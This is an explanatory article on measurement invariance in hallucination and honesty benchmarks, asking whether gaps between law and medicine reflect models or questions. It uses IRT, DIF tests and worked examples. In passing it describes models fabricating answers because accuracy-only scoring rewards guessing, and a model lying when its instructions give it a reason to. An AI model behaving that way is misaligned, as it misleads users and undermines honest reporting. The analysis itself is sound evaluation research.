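# Testing whether hallucination and honesty measures work the same way across knowledge domains

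## What hallucination and honesty measures record, and how a domain gap arises

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present false statements as fact, and do so as fluently as when they are right. Researchers call these statements fabrications or hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "confident, plausible falsehoods". To estimate how often a model fabricates, developers and independent testers run it on a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks sort their questions into domains, or fields of knowledge such as law and medicine, and report a separate rate for each.

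Suppose a model has a higher measured fabrication rate on a benchmark's law questions than on its medical questions. The model may be less truthful about law, the law questions may have been harder, or the people and programs that checked the answers may have made more mistakes with the legal ones. We can conclude that the model is less truthful about law only if the rate measures the same property in the same way in both fields. Psychologists who build tests for people call this condition measurement invariance, and they have methods for checking it.

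### From questions to a number

A benchmark item is a question with its reference answer and scoring rule. The choice of items partly determines the error rate. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One human annotator wrote each question, a second answered it independently, and the question stayed only if their answers matched. The writer also read four responses from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. The high error rates on SimpleQA therefore come partly from this filter. ChatGPT sorted the questions into topics such as politics and art only after they were finished, so the procedure did not ensure that the topics were equally difficult.

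The tester then puts each item to the model, and the wording of the prompt can change the results a lot. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the research group's own runs of a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

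A verifier decides which answers are false. It may be a human expert, a grading model (a second language model that compares the answer with the reference), a program that searches the web for evidence, or a lookup in a database. SimpleQA uses a grading model that marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. One of its questions asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "I don't know" is not attempted, and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. An answer that names Weghorst but tentatively adds that van Dijk scored too is also incorrect. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a grade for partly correct answers, such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8.

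Benchmarks differ in how they grade wrong answers that are hedged or vague. Under SimpleQA's rules, a wrong answer counts as wrong however much the model hedges. In *HalluScore* (2026), a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty counts as an error but not as a hallucination, and the grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) generally exempt answers that are wrong but vague. If a model hedges more about medicine than about law, the choice between these rules changes the measured gap between the two fields, even though the model's answers are the same.

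The scores go into a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. The items in a domain form a block of columns. One set of items can yield several matrices. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, covers 84 benchmarks in 120 variants, many of which apply different scoring conditions to the same items.

### Three hallucination rates

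Every hallucination rate has the number of incorrect answers on top. Benchmarks differ in what they put underneath. Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partly correct ones, i for incorrect ones and n for the questions on which the model abstained, that is, declined to answer or admitted that it did not know. Three rates are in use:

- per question: i / (c + p + i + n)
- per attempted answer: i / (c + p + i)
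- per question not answered correctly: i / (p + i + n)

Kalai and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate per question. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, calculate it per attempted answer, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) likewise excludes abstentions from the denominator. Jackson and colleagues calculate it per question not answered correctly, as does Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of their benchmark. The medical benchmark *MedMemoryBench* (2026) uses a similar measure. It counts refusals as incorrect responses and reports the share of incorrect responses that were not refusals.

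Imagine a model that faces 100 questions in each of two domains and gives no partly correct answers.

| | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 70 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 20 |
| Abstained | 30 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate per question | 30% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate per attempted answer | 43% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate per question not answered correctly | 50% | 67% |

Per question, law looks worse by ten points. Per attempted answer the gap doubles. Per question not answered correctly, medicine looks worse, by 17 points. The model failed to give a correct answer to only 30 medical questions, but on 20 of those it gave a false answer instead of abstaining. In law it failed on 60 and gave a false answer to half of them. A simple identity ties the figures together:

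rate per question = (1 − accuracy) × rate per question not answered correctly

The share of all questions that get a fabricated answer is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for law and 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.2 for medicine. So a model can be more likely to fabricate in medicine when it lacks the answer, yet fabricate less often there overall because it lacks the answer less often.

Such reversals also occur in published results, at least between models. In the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku gave false answers to 20% of all questions and GPT-4o to 61%. But Haiku attempted only a quarter of the questions, and about 79% of its attempts were false, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. Among the questions each model did not answer correctly, Haiku again had the lower rate of false answers, at 21% compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

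News reports can also misstate a rate's denominator. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but it lists 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Correct and incorrect answers cannot make up 54% and 88% of the same total. The right denominator is the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the 88% rate comes to about 40% of all questions.

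The choice of formula does not always change how domains rank. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how well models name the authors of academic papers, ranks academic fields in the same order under all three of its own definitions. However, those definitions differ in how they weigh invented authors against omitted ones, whereas the order in the table above reverses because of abstention.

### Accuracy, fabrication, abstention and honesty

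When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Canberra" is accurate, one that states "Sydney" as fact has fabricated, and one that says it does not know has abstained. Because models can abstain, a model's accuracy does not determine how often it fabricates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

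Kalai and colleagues show why such rankings encourage fabrication. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If instead a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it abstains, so the amount of abstention measured on a benchmark depends partly on the benchmark's scoring rules.

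Honesty, unlike the properties above, is agreement between what a model asserts and what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. In a related example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That answer has been false since the Paris games of 2024, but it agrees with the training data, and it is honest if the model believes it. Bang and colleagues count the answer as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination, because they define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input. Most of the benchmarks above would treat it like any other false answer.

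A model would be dishonest if it named Canberra as Australia's capital when it had no reason to mislead, but answered "Sydney" when its instructions gave it one. To detect this, a tester needs a separate estimate of what the model believes, because comparing its answer with a reference answer doesn't provide that. The MASK benchmark uses such an estimate to measure honesty.

### Three sources of a gap

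Model behaviour, item difficulty and verification can each open a gap between two domains.

Most readers of a benchmark want to know about the model's behaviour, such as whether it invents an answer it lacks more often in law than in medicine. The rate per question not answered correctly comes closest to measuring this, but it leaves out lucky guesses because they count as correct answers. It therefore misses more of the model's guessing in domains where guesses succeed more often, for instance because few answers are plausible.

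Differences in difficulty can change hallucination and abstention rates even when a model handles both fields the same way. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten levels by how central they are in Wikipedia's link network, a proxy for how often their content appears in training data. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on the obscure pages. Llama 3.1 405B kept a fairly steady hallucination rate per attempted answer but gave fewer correct answers on the obscure pages, where its model family refused more often. Two domains that differed only in obscurity would therefore show a hallucination gap for some models and mainly an abstention gap for others. Changing a benchmark's questions can similarly shift scores over time. Most models' net scores fell when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its benchmark in October 2026, a drop the company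 attributes to the new question set rather than the models.

Verifier errors also affect the count. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit in which 235 of 606 flagged hallucinations (39%) were verifier errors. In the worked example, an error rate of one in three among the law answers marked false would be enough to erase the per-question gap. If ten of those 30 answers were actually correct, the true counts for law would be 50 correct, 20 incorrect and 30 abstained, and the hallucination rate per question would be 20%, the same as in medicine.

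### Item response theory, DIF and measurement invariance

Separating the difficulty of a test from the ability of the person taking it is an old problem in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models for doing so. It starts from a latent trait, an unobserved property such as knowledge, and gives the chance that a test-taker with a certain level of the trait succeeds on a certain item. In the two-parameter model that chance is

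P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's level of the trait and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination a sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. A test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. The logarithm of the odds of success is a(θ − b), measured in logits.

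If items have a = 1, a model with θ = 1 will get about 40% of the law items right when their difficulty is 1.4, and about 70% of the medical items right when their difficulty is 0.15. These are the accuracies in the table above, but here the model has the same level of knowledge in both domains.

The analyst must also decide what counts as success. If only correct answers count, the model in the table succeeds on 40 law questions and 70 medical ones, and θ represents knowledge. If any response without a false statement counts, abstentions are successes too, so the totals rise to 70 in law and 80 in medicine, and θ represents a mixture of knowledge and caution.

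IRT in this form assumes that an item has the same parameters for everyone. Critics of IQ tests gave psychometricians reason to doubt this, arguing that the tests were culturally biased and that gaps between groups came from the tests themselves. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers from different groups have different chances of success on it despite having the same level of the trait. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores might be easier for pupils who know cricket than for others who are equally good at arithmetic. In the formula, a or b then differs between the groups. A whole measure has measurement invariance when it relates to the latent trait in the same way in every group. Without invariance, two people with the same level of the trait can have different expected scores because they belong to different groups.

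DIF is not always a fault in the test. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* distinguishes benign DIF, where the trait really does appear differently in the two groups, from adverse DIF, where the difference is an artefact, for example because one group understands a word differently. No statistical method can tell them apart unambiguously, so researchers have to interview members of the groups or ask experts to review the items.

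In all these uses, the groups consist of people who answer the same items. In a comparison of law with medicine, the same models answer in both domains, but the items differ. No item belongs to both domains, so an analyst cannot check whether a shared item is easier in one of them. The comparison instead requires item-side invariance, which means that what makes an item difficult must work the same way in each domain. For example, if questions about obscure facts are harder than questions about famous ones, the difference in difficulty should be the same in law as in medicine.

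## Theory: why a gap between domains cannot be read off the scores alone

Whether a gap between law and medicine comes from the models or from the questions, the scores can look exactly the same. To see why, take the two-parameter model with every discrimination set to 1, which psychometricians call the Rasch model, and give each language model a separate trait level in each domain:

logit P = θ(model, domain) − b(item)

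Now raise every model's law level by a constant c, and raise the difficulty of every law item by the same c. The two changes cancel:

(θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b

The predicted probabilities don't change, so the new values fit the response matrix exactly as well as the old ones. But the average gap between the models' law and medicine levels has changed by c. The gap is therefore not identified, meaning that many values of it fit the data equally well. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the same shift applies to every new model and every new law item.

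### Two models, two domains

Suppose that all items within a domain are equally difficult. Model A answers 50% of the law items and 73% of the medical items correctly, and model B answers 73% correctly in both domains. In logits, 50% is 0 and 73% is about 1. If we set the difficulty of the medical items at 0, both models have a level of about 1 in medicine. Their levels in law depend on the difficulty we assume for the law items.

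| Difficulty of law items | A's level in law | B's level in law | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | A is weaker in law than in medicine, and B is equally good at both |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A is somewhat weaker in law, and B somewhat stronger |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | A is equally good at both, and B is stronger in law |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Both are stronger in law |

Every row predicts the same four scores. If we look at model A alone, we can explain its 23-point gap equally well by harder law items, by A's weakness in law, or by any mixture of the two.

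In every row, model B is one logit above A in law and level with A in medicine. No shift removes this difference between the domains, because a shift moves both models together. If discriminations can vary, we can also stretch the law scale by multiplying all the law levels and difficulties by a positive number and dividing the discriminations by it, but B's lead in law stays positive and the difference in medicine stays zero. So A compares worse with B in law than in medicine, but we can't tell from the scores whether A has a weakness in law or B has a strength.

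The ambiguity also affects ordinary DIF analyses. Wallin and Huang (2026), in a review also titled *Differential Item Functioning*, show that an analyst can raise one group's trait levels and make every item correspondingly harder for that group without changing the predictions. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) concludes that separating DIF from a difference in the groups' trait levels requires further assumptions.

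Ordinary DIF analyses solve the problem with an anchor, an item that the analyst assumes is equally difficult for both groups. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items work the same way in both groups, while the other two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If the analyst wrongly anchors on the item with the 0.8-logit difference, that group's estimated average level rises by 0.8, the three fair items appear biased against it, and the anchor looks fair. An analyst who knows of no anchor can instead assume that most items are fair and choose the shift that minimizes the total amount of DIF. This gives the right answer in the example because the median item has no DIF. Tests such as Mantel-Haenszel, which compare people with equal total scores, also need most of the items in the total to be fair.

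None of these solutions carries over to law and medicine, which have no items in common.

### Linking the domains through the models

The same models answer in both domains, so they might be used to put the two domains on one scale. Psychometricians call this common-person linking. It works if both sets of items measure the same ability, because a model's level should then be the same in each. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use it to save computation. They split a large pool of items into subsets of at least 100, estimate the difficulties in each subset separately, and then use the models, all of which answered every item, to put the subsets on one scale.

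The study is meant to test whether models have the same average level of the measured trait in law and medicine. Linking the two domains through the models assumes that they do, so the analysis attributes the whole difference in average scores to the items.

The result for a single model then depends on which other models are in the pool. If A and B are the only models and we set their average ability equal in both domains, the law items appear 0.5 logits harder than the medical ones, and A appears 0.5 logits weaker in law than in medicine. If the pool has nine models like A and one like B, the law items appear 0.9 logits harder and A appears only 0.1 logits weaker in law, even though A's answers haven't changed.

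Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this kind of choice openly in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*. They analyse the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers subjects from law to abstract algebra. In every subject they set the models' average level to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, because the data do not determine either. A model that scores 0.5 in both law and chemistry is half a standard deviation above the average model in each, but we cannot tell from this whether it knows as much law as chemistry. The average also depends on which models are in the pool, and about 98% of them are community-made variants, mostly of a small set of base models.

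Xie and colleagues also find that models that do well in one subject usually do well in others, with a median correlation of 0.92 between subjects. Even a perfect correlation would leave the average gap between subjects undetermined, because a correlation stays the same when every model's law score drops by the same amount. High correlations are therefore not enough to justify treating the subjects as one ability.

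Examiners have argued about the same problem in school exams for decades. Coe (2007), in *Common Examinee Methods*, describes 583,300 pupils in England who took GCSEs, the exams for 16-year-olds, in both English and mathematics in 2004. On average, they scored 0.3 of a grade higher in English. The mathematics exam may have been harder or more severely graded, but the pupils may also have had better English teachers or worked harder at English. The gap was 0.6 of a grade for girls and 0.04 for boys, so the apparent difficulty of mathematics depended on who took the exam, just as the difficulty of the law items above depends on the pool of models.

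More elaborate statistics have not settled the matter. In *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2024*, Brylka and He fit a Rasch model that treats exam subjects as items. They note that this assumes one common ability behind subjects as different as art and physics, and they warn against concluding from the statistics alone that examiners grade a subject more harshly. In *Subject difficulty*, Bramley objects that it is unclear what this ability would be, since nobody designed the subjects to measure one. He describes a Dutch study in which a single-ability model predicted that science students would do nearly as well in French and German as students who had chosen languages, although their results in the compulsory Dutch and English exams suggested otherwise. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers allowed for several abilities.

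In schools, pupils choose many of their subjects, so the group that takes physics differs from the group that takes media studies. Testing language models avoids this selection problem because a tester can put every question to every model. But even a complete response matrix doesn't identify the average gap between domains.

### Levels of invariance

How much must two groups have in common before we can compare their averages? Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the use of human tests for AI, restate the definition of measurement invariance that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993:

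F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the responses, ξ for the latent trait, g for a group and F for the distribution of responses. The equation means that once we know someone's trait level, knowing their group does not help us predict their responses any better.

Researchers usually check this with a linear model of each response:

X = α + λξ + ε

The loading λ is the amount by which the response rises with the trait, the intercept α is the expected response when the trait is zero, and ε is noise. The loading corresponds to an item's discrimination in IRT. The intercept corresponds to its easiness. As *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains, researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

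- Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the trait in each group.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one unit of the trait means the same in each group. Researchers can then compare how strongly the trait is related to other things.
- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Researchers need it to compare the groups' average levels.

These levels correspond to kinds of DIF. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument* describes unequal loadings as non-uniform DIF, where one group's advantage changes with the trait level, and unequal intercepts as uniform DIF, where the advantage is constant.

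Item-side invariance, which concerns what makes items difficult, has matching levels. Suppose that difficulty depends on how obscure a fact is:

b(item) = β₀(domain) + β₁(domain) × obscurity + remainder

| Level | Same items, different groups of test-takers | Same models, different groups of items |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the trait | The same features, such as obscurity, make items difficult |
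| Metric | Loadings are equal | Each feature adds the same number of logits (equal β₁) |
| Scalar | Intercepts are also equal | Items with the same features are equally difficult (equal β₀) |

An analyst can test the metric level on the item side, provided that a logit means the same in both domains. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, run such a test on MMLU's science and non-science questions and describe it as an analogue of measurement invariance rather than invariance itself. At the scalar level, adding c to the difficulty of every law item raises β₀ for law by c and changes nothing else in the equation, so the intercept now includes the unidentified constant from the start of this section. An analyst can use the scores to show that the slopes differ between law and medicine, which would count against the comparison, but not to show that the intercepts are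 equal, which a comparison of average levels requires.

### Outside information that could fix the gap

The missing constant must come from a source other than the models' scores. If we learned from such a source that the law items were 0.4 logits harder than the medical ones, model A's level in law would be 0.4. Item difficulty would then account for 0.4 of its one-logit gap, and weaker knowledge of law for the other 0.6. Model B would be 0.4 logits stronger in law than in medicine.

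One possible source for the constant is a human reference group. A tester could give the law items to newly qualified lawyers and the medical items to newly qualified doctors, then choose the constant that puts the two professions at the same level. Calling a model "weaker in law" would then mean that it is further behind the lawyers than behind the doctors. This assumes that the two professions have equal command of their fields, and that questions which are hard for people are equally hard for language models. Sühr and colleagues give reasons to doubt the second assumption. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population, and its item parameters may not hold outside that population.

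Anchors can also come from matched facts. A tester could ask the same form of question in both domains, such as what year a court or a hospital opened, about facts that appear equally often in training data. If the tester has matched everything that affects difficulty, the paired questions are equally difficult and can serve as anchors.

Translated benchmarks come close to this design, because each question exists in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares item difficulties across translations of two benchmarks, using answers from about 100 models. Its anchors are the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks change least between languages, so it doesn't have to assume that models are equally able in each language. It finds that some items shift much more than others in translation. The method still relies on an assumption,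 because if translation into Swahili made every question harder by the same amount, the ranks wouldn't change and the lower scores would look like weaker ability in Swahili. Comparing law with medicine is harder still, because a legal fact can't be translated into a medical one, and someone has to judge which medical fact is similar to it.

A tester can also measure difficulty without using the scores of the models under test. For example, Bang and colleagues used a link-based measure of obscurity for Wikipedia pages. With such a measure, the tester can compare law and medical questions at the same level of obscurity. However, the comparison depends on how well the measure captures difficulty. If legal questions are also difficult because the answer varies between jurisdictions, a measure of obscurity won't capture this, and the extra difficulty will look like a weakness of the models.

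### Not knowing, and answering anyway

The argument so far applies to correct answers. Fabrication has two parts, because a model has to lack the answer and then give one anyway. Let k be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, and g the share of the remaining questions that it answers regardless. If it always answers correctly when it knows, and its guesses are always wrong, then

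fabrications per question = (1 − k) × g

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of the medical questions and 30% of the law questions, and it answers half of the rest anyway in both domains. It fabricates on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of all the medical questions and 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of all the law questions, so law looks much worse. But among the questions it can't answer correctly, the rate is 50% in both domains, so the whole gap comes from how many questions it can answer correctly. The scores can't show whether the model has less knowledge of law or the law questions were harder, but we don't need to know that for this comparison.

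This is the main argument for the rate per question not answered correctly. Under the assumptions above, that rate equals g. When the assumptions fail, the rate can differ between domains even though the model behaves the same way in both, or fail to show a real difference in behaviour.

Lucky guesses are the simplest case. If a share r of the guesses is correct, the rate per question not answered correctly becomes

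g(1 − r) / (1 − gr)

With g at 50%, the rate is 50% when guesses never succeed and 43% when a quarter of them do.

Firmly held misconceptions are a harder problem. A model trained on many repetitions of a legal myth, such as the claim that undercover police officers must identify themselves if asked, may repeat it with full confidence. It is then stating a false belief rather than guessing. Suppose the model in the example has such false beliefs about 20% of the law questions, correct beliefs about 30% and no belief about the other half. As before, it answers half of the questions on which it has no belief. Its false answers now cover 20% + 25% = 45% of the law questions, which is 64% of those it didn't answer correctly, compared with 50% in medicine. The difference is real and matters to users, but it comes from what the model learned about law, not from a greater willingness to guess. Teaching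 the model to abstain when it is unsure would therefore do little to reduce the errors caused by these false beliefs.

Knowledge also comes in degrees. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions it almost knows and 30% of those it knows nothing about. If it almost knows 30 of its 40 unknown medical questions and knows nothing about the other 10, it fabricates answers to 24 of them, or 60%. If it almost knows 20 of its 70 unknown law questions and knows nothing about the other 50, it fabricates answers to 29, or 41%. The model follows the same policy in both domains, yet it looks worse in medicine because the unknown questions there are easier. Dividing by the number of unknown questions therefore corrects for how many there are, but their difficulty can still affect the result.

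Finally, a model may decline to answer a question when it knows the answer, for instance because its developer trained it to be careful with medical advice. If the model in the example declined 10 of the 60 medical questions it could have answered, it would still fabricate 20 answers, but the number of questions not answered correctly would rise from 40 to 50. Its rate would fall from 50% to 40%, although it would guess just as often when it lacks the answer.

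### What a domain score should estimate

Many readers of a benchmark need scores that include the effect of difficulty, which the discussion above treats as something to remove. A law firm considering buying access to a model wants to know how often its lawyers will get a false answer. If lawyers ask harder questions than doctors do, the model will give lawyers false answers more often, and the firm would not see this in a score corrected for difficulty.

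Jo and Wilson (2026) trace the disagreement to two theories of capability. Most AI evaluations implicitly follow classical test theory, in which a model's capability is its average performance over some distribution of questions. Item response theory (IRT) treats capability as a latent trait that produces the answers, so two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities. Jo and Wilson consider neither theory strictly better and ask evaluators to state which one they use.

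If the target is an average over questions, the identification problem disappears, because Model A's error rates of 50% in law and 27% in medicine are themselves the quantities of interest and the gap does not have to be divided between the model and the items. But the questions must then represent what users ask. Suppose a model gets 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard questions wrong in either domain. If half of the law questions and a fifth of the medical questions are hard, its error rates will be 30% in law and 18% in medicine. This 12-point gap is a real difference in risk if the proportions match what lawyers and doctors ask, but if they reflect the benchmark writers' habits, it does not show how often the model will mislead either group. SimpleQA is not a sample of ordinary use, because it was filtered for questions that models get wrong.

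Coe found that much of the argument about exams came from a similar confusion. Some people called a subject harder if it demanded more advanced skills. Others called it harder if similar pupils were less likely to get a given grade in it, whatever the reason, and still others if a given grade in it indicated more general ability. A method can be valid for one of these meanings and invalid for another. For example, pupils' A-level grades in psychology in England averaged 0.9 higher than those of comparable pupils in chemistry. A university history tutor who uses the grades to judge general ability has reason to adjust for the difference, even if the psychology pupils had better teachers and fully earned their grades.

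Sühr and colleagues discuss a more modest defence of benchmarks, which is that they only need to rank models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition test sets, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. The identification argument doesn't undermine this use, because shifting all the scores in a domain or rescaling them by a positive factor doesn't change the order of the models. A law firm can still choose the model that does best on law questions. The defence doesn't cover the claim that a model is more truthful about medicine than about law, because that claim compares two domains.

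The error rate on real questions is worth measuring, but it depends on the users as well as the model. It will fall if lawyers learn which questions to avoid, and rise if they begin to trust the model with harder ones, even if the model stays the same. To find out whether training has made a model less prone to inventing legal answers, a developer has to separate these changes in use from changes in the model, which requires the outside information described above.

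## How the tests work, and what simulations say about them

Psychometricians' DIF tests can find questions on which some models do better or worse than their overall results predict. With some changes, the tests can also show whether those questions cluster in one domain, but they can't determine the missing constant between law and medicine.

The tests compare models that perform similarly overall. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from impact, which is the difference between two groups' success rates on a question without that matching. If one family of models generally fabricates less than another, it will fabricate less on most questions, and that difference is impact rather than DIF.

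### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, showed how to detect DIF with a method from medical statistics. Suppose an analyst checks one legal question for DIF between two model families, A and B, with 80 models each. A model succeeds on a question if it does not fabricate. The analyst counts each model's successes on the whole benchmark and sorts the models into low and high scorers. Real analyses use finer bands. The *difmh* command in the statistics package Stata builds a separate table for every total score, and Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, use ten ability bands.

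| | A: no fabrication | A: fabrication | B: no fabrication | B: fabrication | Odds ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| High scorers | 30 | 10 | 36 | 4 | 3 |

To combine the bands, the analyst multiplies B's successes by A's failures in each band, divides by the 80 models in the band, and adds up the results. The analyst then does the same with B's failures and A's successes, and divides the first sum by the second:

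(20 × 30/80 + 36 × 10/80) / (20 × 10/80 + 4 × 30/80) = 12/4 = 3

B's odds of avoiding a fabrication on this question are three times those of A models with similar totals.

A significance test compares B's successes with the number we would expect if family made no difference. We would expect 15 among the low scorers and 33 among the high scorers, and B has eight more than that total. The chi-square statistic is 7.3, which would be exceeded by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.4 to 6.4.

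The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test developer, converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. Here delta is −2.58, and the minus sign means that the question favours B, which serves as the reference group. Maeda and Lu give the ETS categories:

- A (negligible): delta is smaller than 1 in size, or not significantly different from zero.
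- B (intermediate): delta is at least 1 in size and significantly different from zero, but does not meet the conditions for C.
- C (large): delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.

One logit equals 2.35 delta units, so the thresholds of 1 and 1.5 correspond to 0.43 and 0.64 logits.

Whether the legal question belongs in category C depends on whether the significance test is one-sided or two-sided. The question's delta has a standard error of 0.91 and lies 1.74 standard errors beyond 1. It passes a one-sided test at the 5% level but fails the two-sided test prescribed in *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, part of the documentation for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps. Even a threefold difference in odds is therefore borderline with 160 models. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for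 category C often has low detection rates even in large samples.

Dropping the significance test causes the opposite problem, which is that too many fair questions get flagged. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026), which implements Mantel-Haenszel for AI response matrices, flags every question whose delta is above 1 or below −1, even if the result isn't significant. With 20 models per family and success rates like those in the table, sampling error alone would push roughly half of all fair questions past that threshold.

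### Logistic regression

Mantel-Haenszel assumes that one family's advantage is the same for low and high scorers. Logistic regression can check this. It predicts success on the question from the total score t, the group g, and their product:

logit P = τ₀ + τ₁t + τ₂g + τ₃(t × g)

Stata's *diflogistic* first refits this model without the last term. If the fit becomes significantly worse, the group's advantage changes with the total score, and the question has non-uniform DIF. If not, the command also removes the group term τ₂g, and a significantly worse fit then indicates uniform DIF.

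With g = 1 for family B, t = 0 for low scorers and t = 1 for high scorers, τ₂ in the example is 1.1, the logarithm of 3, and τ₃ is zero, so the DIF is uniform. If A instead avoided fabrication 36 times among the high scorers and B only 30 times, with the low scorers unchanged, B's odds of avoiding it would be three times A's among low scorers and a third of A's among high scorers. Because these opposite advantages largely cancel, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio would fall to 1.3 and delta would be −0.6, which counts as negligible. Logistic regression would detect the reversal, with τ₃ at −2.2. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) notes that Mantel-Haenszel is not designed to detect this kind of DIF.

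An example in Stata's manual applies both tests to 1,500 students' answers to nine mathematics and science questions. The Mantel-Haenszel test shows significant differences between boys and girls on four questions. Logistic regression classifies the differences on three of these as uniform. On the fourth, Mantel-Haenszel shows a modest advantage for boys, but logistic regression shows that the difference between the sexes changes with the total score.

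Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, simulated a 41-question test 1,000 times under each of 210 conditions, with 100 to 500 test-takers per group. Tests aimed at one kind of DIF performed consistently better than a general test for either kind. An analyst who suspects that a model family has a constant advantage on legal questions would therefore do better to test for that directly.

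### Likelihood-ratio tests and factor analysis

Both methods so far use the total score as a stand-in for the latent trait, and the total is noisy. Suppose family B is better overall. Among models with the same total, the A models are more likely to have been lucky and the B models unlucky. The B models will therefore tend to do better on the question under study even if it is fair. In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett and Kanopka (2026) describe the general problem that adjusting for a sum score, or even for an IRT estimate, doesn't fully adjust for the trait behind it. Their example is the effect of college on income. Longer tests reduce the error, and Paek thought it might not be serious with 41 questions and groups half a standard deviation apart.

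An IRT likelihood-ratio test estimates the trait and the item parameters together. The analyst uses the other questions as anchors and fits the model twice, first with the tested question's difficulty and discrimination equal in both families, then with separate values for each. If separate values raise the log-likelihood by more than about 3, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Multi-group factor analysis applies the same idea to the whole test. The analyst first fits a model with separate loadings and intercepts in each group, then makes the loadings equal across groups, and then the intercepts. A clear loss of fit after equating the loadings counts against metric invariance, and one after equating the intercepts counts against scalar invariance. With ten questions and two groups, each of these two constraints removes ten free parameters and adds one, for the second group's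 spread or average, so the model has nine fewer. Right-or-wrong scores require a logit or probit version, as Mize explains in *IRT in Stata*.

Neither method can treat law and medicine as its two groups, because the two fields have no questions in common.

### Choosing anchors

Analysts rarely know in advance which questions are fair enough to serve as anchors. Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2013) compare four approaches in simulated Rasch data. An analyst can test each question against all the others, or against an anchor of fixed length. The analyst can also start with every question in the anchor and remove those that show DIF, or start with a small anchor and add questions to it. In a Mantel-Haenszel analysis, the removal approach is called purification. The analyst drops the flagged questions from the total score, sorts the models again and repeats the test.

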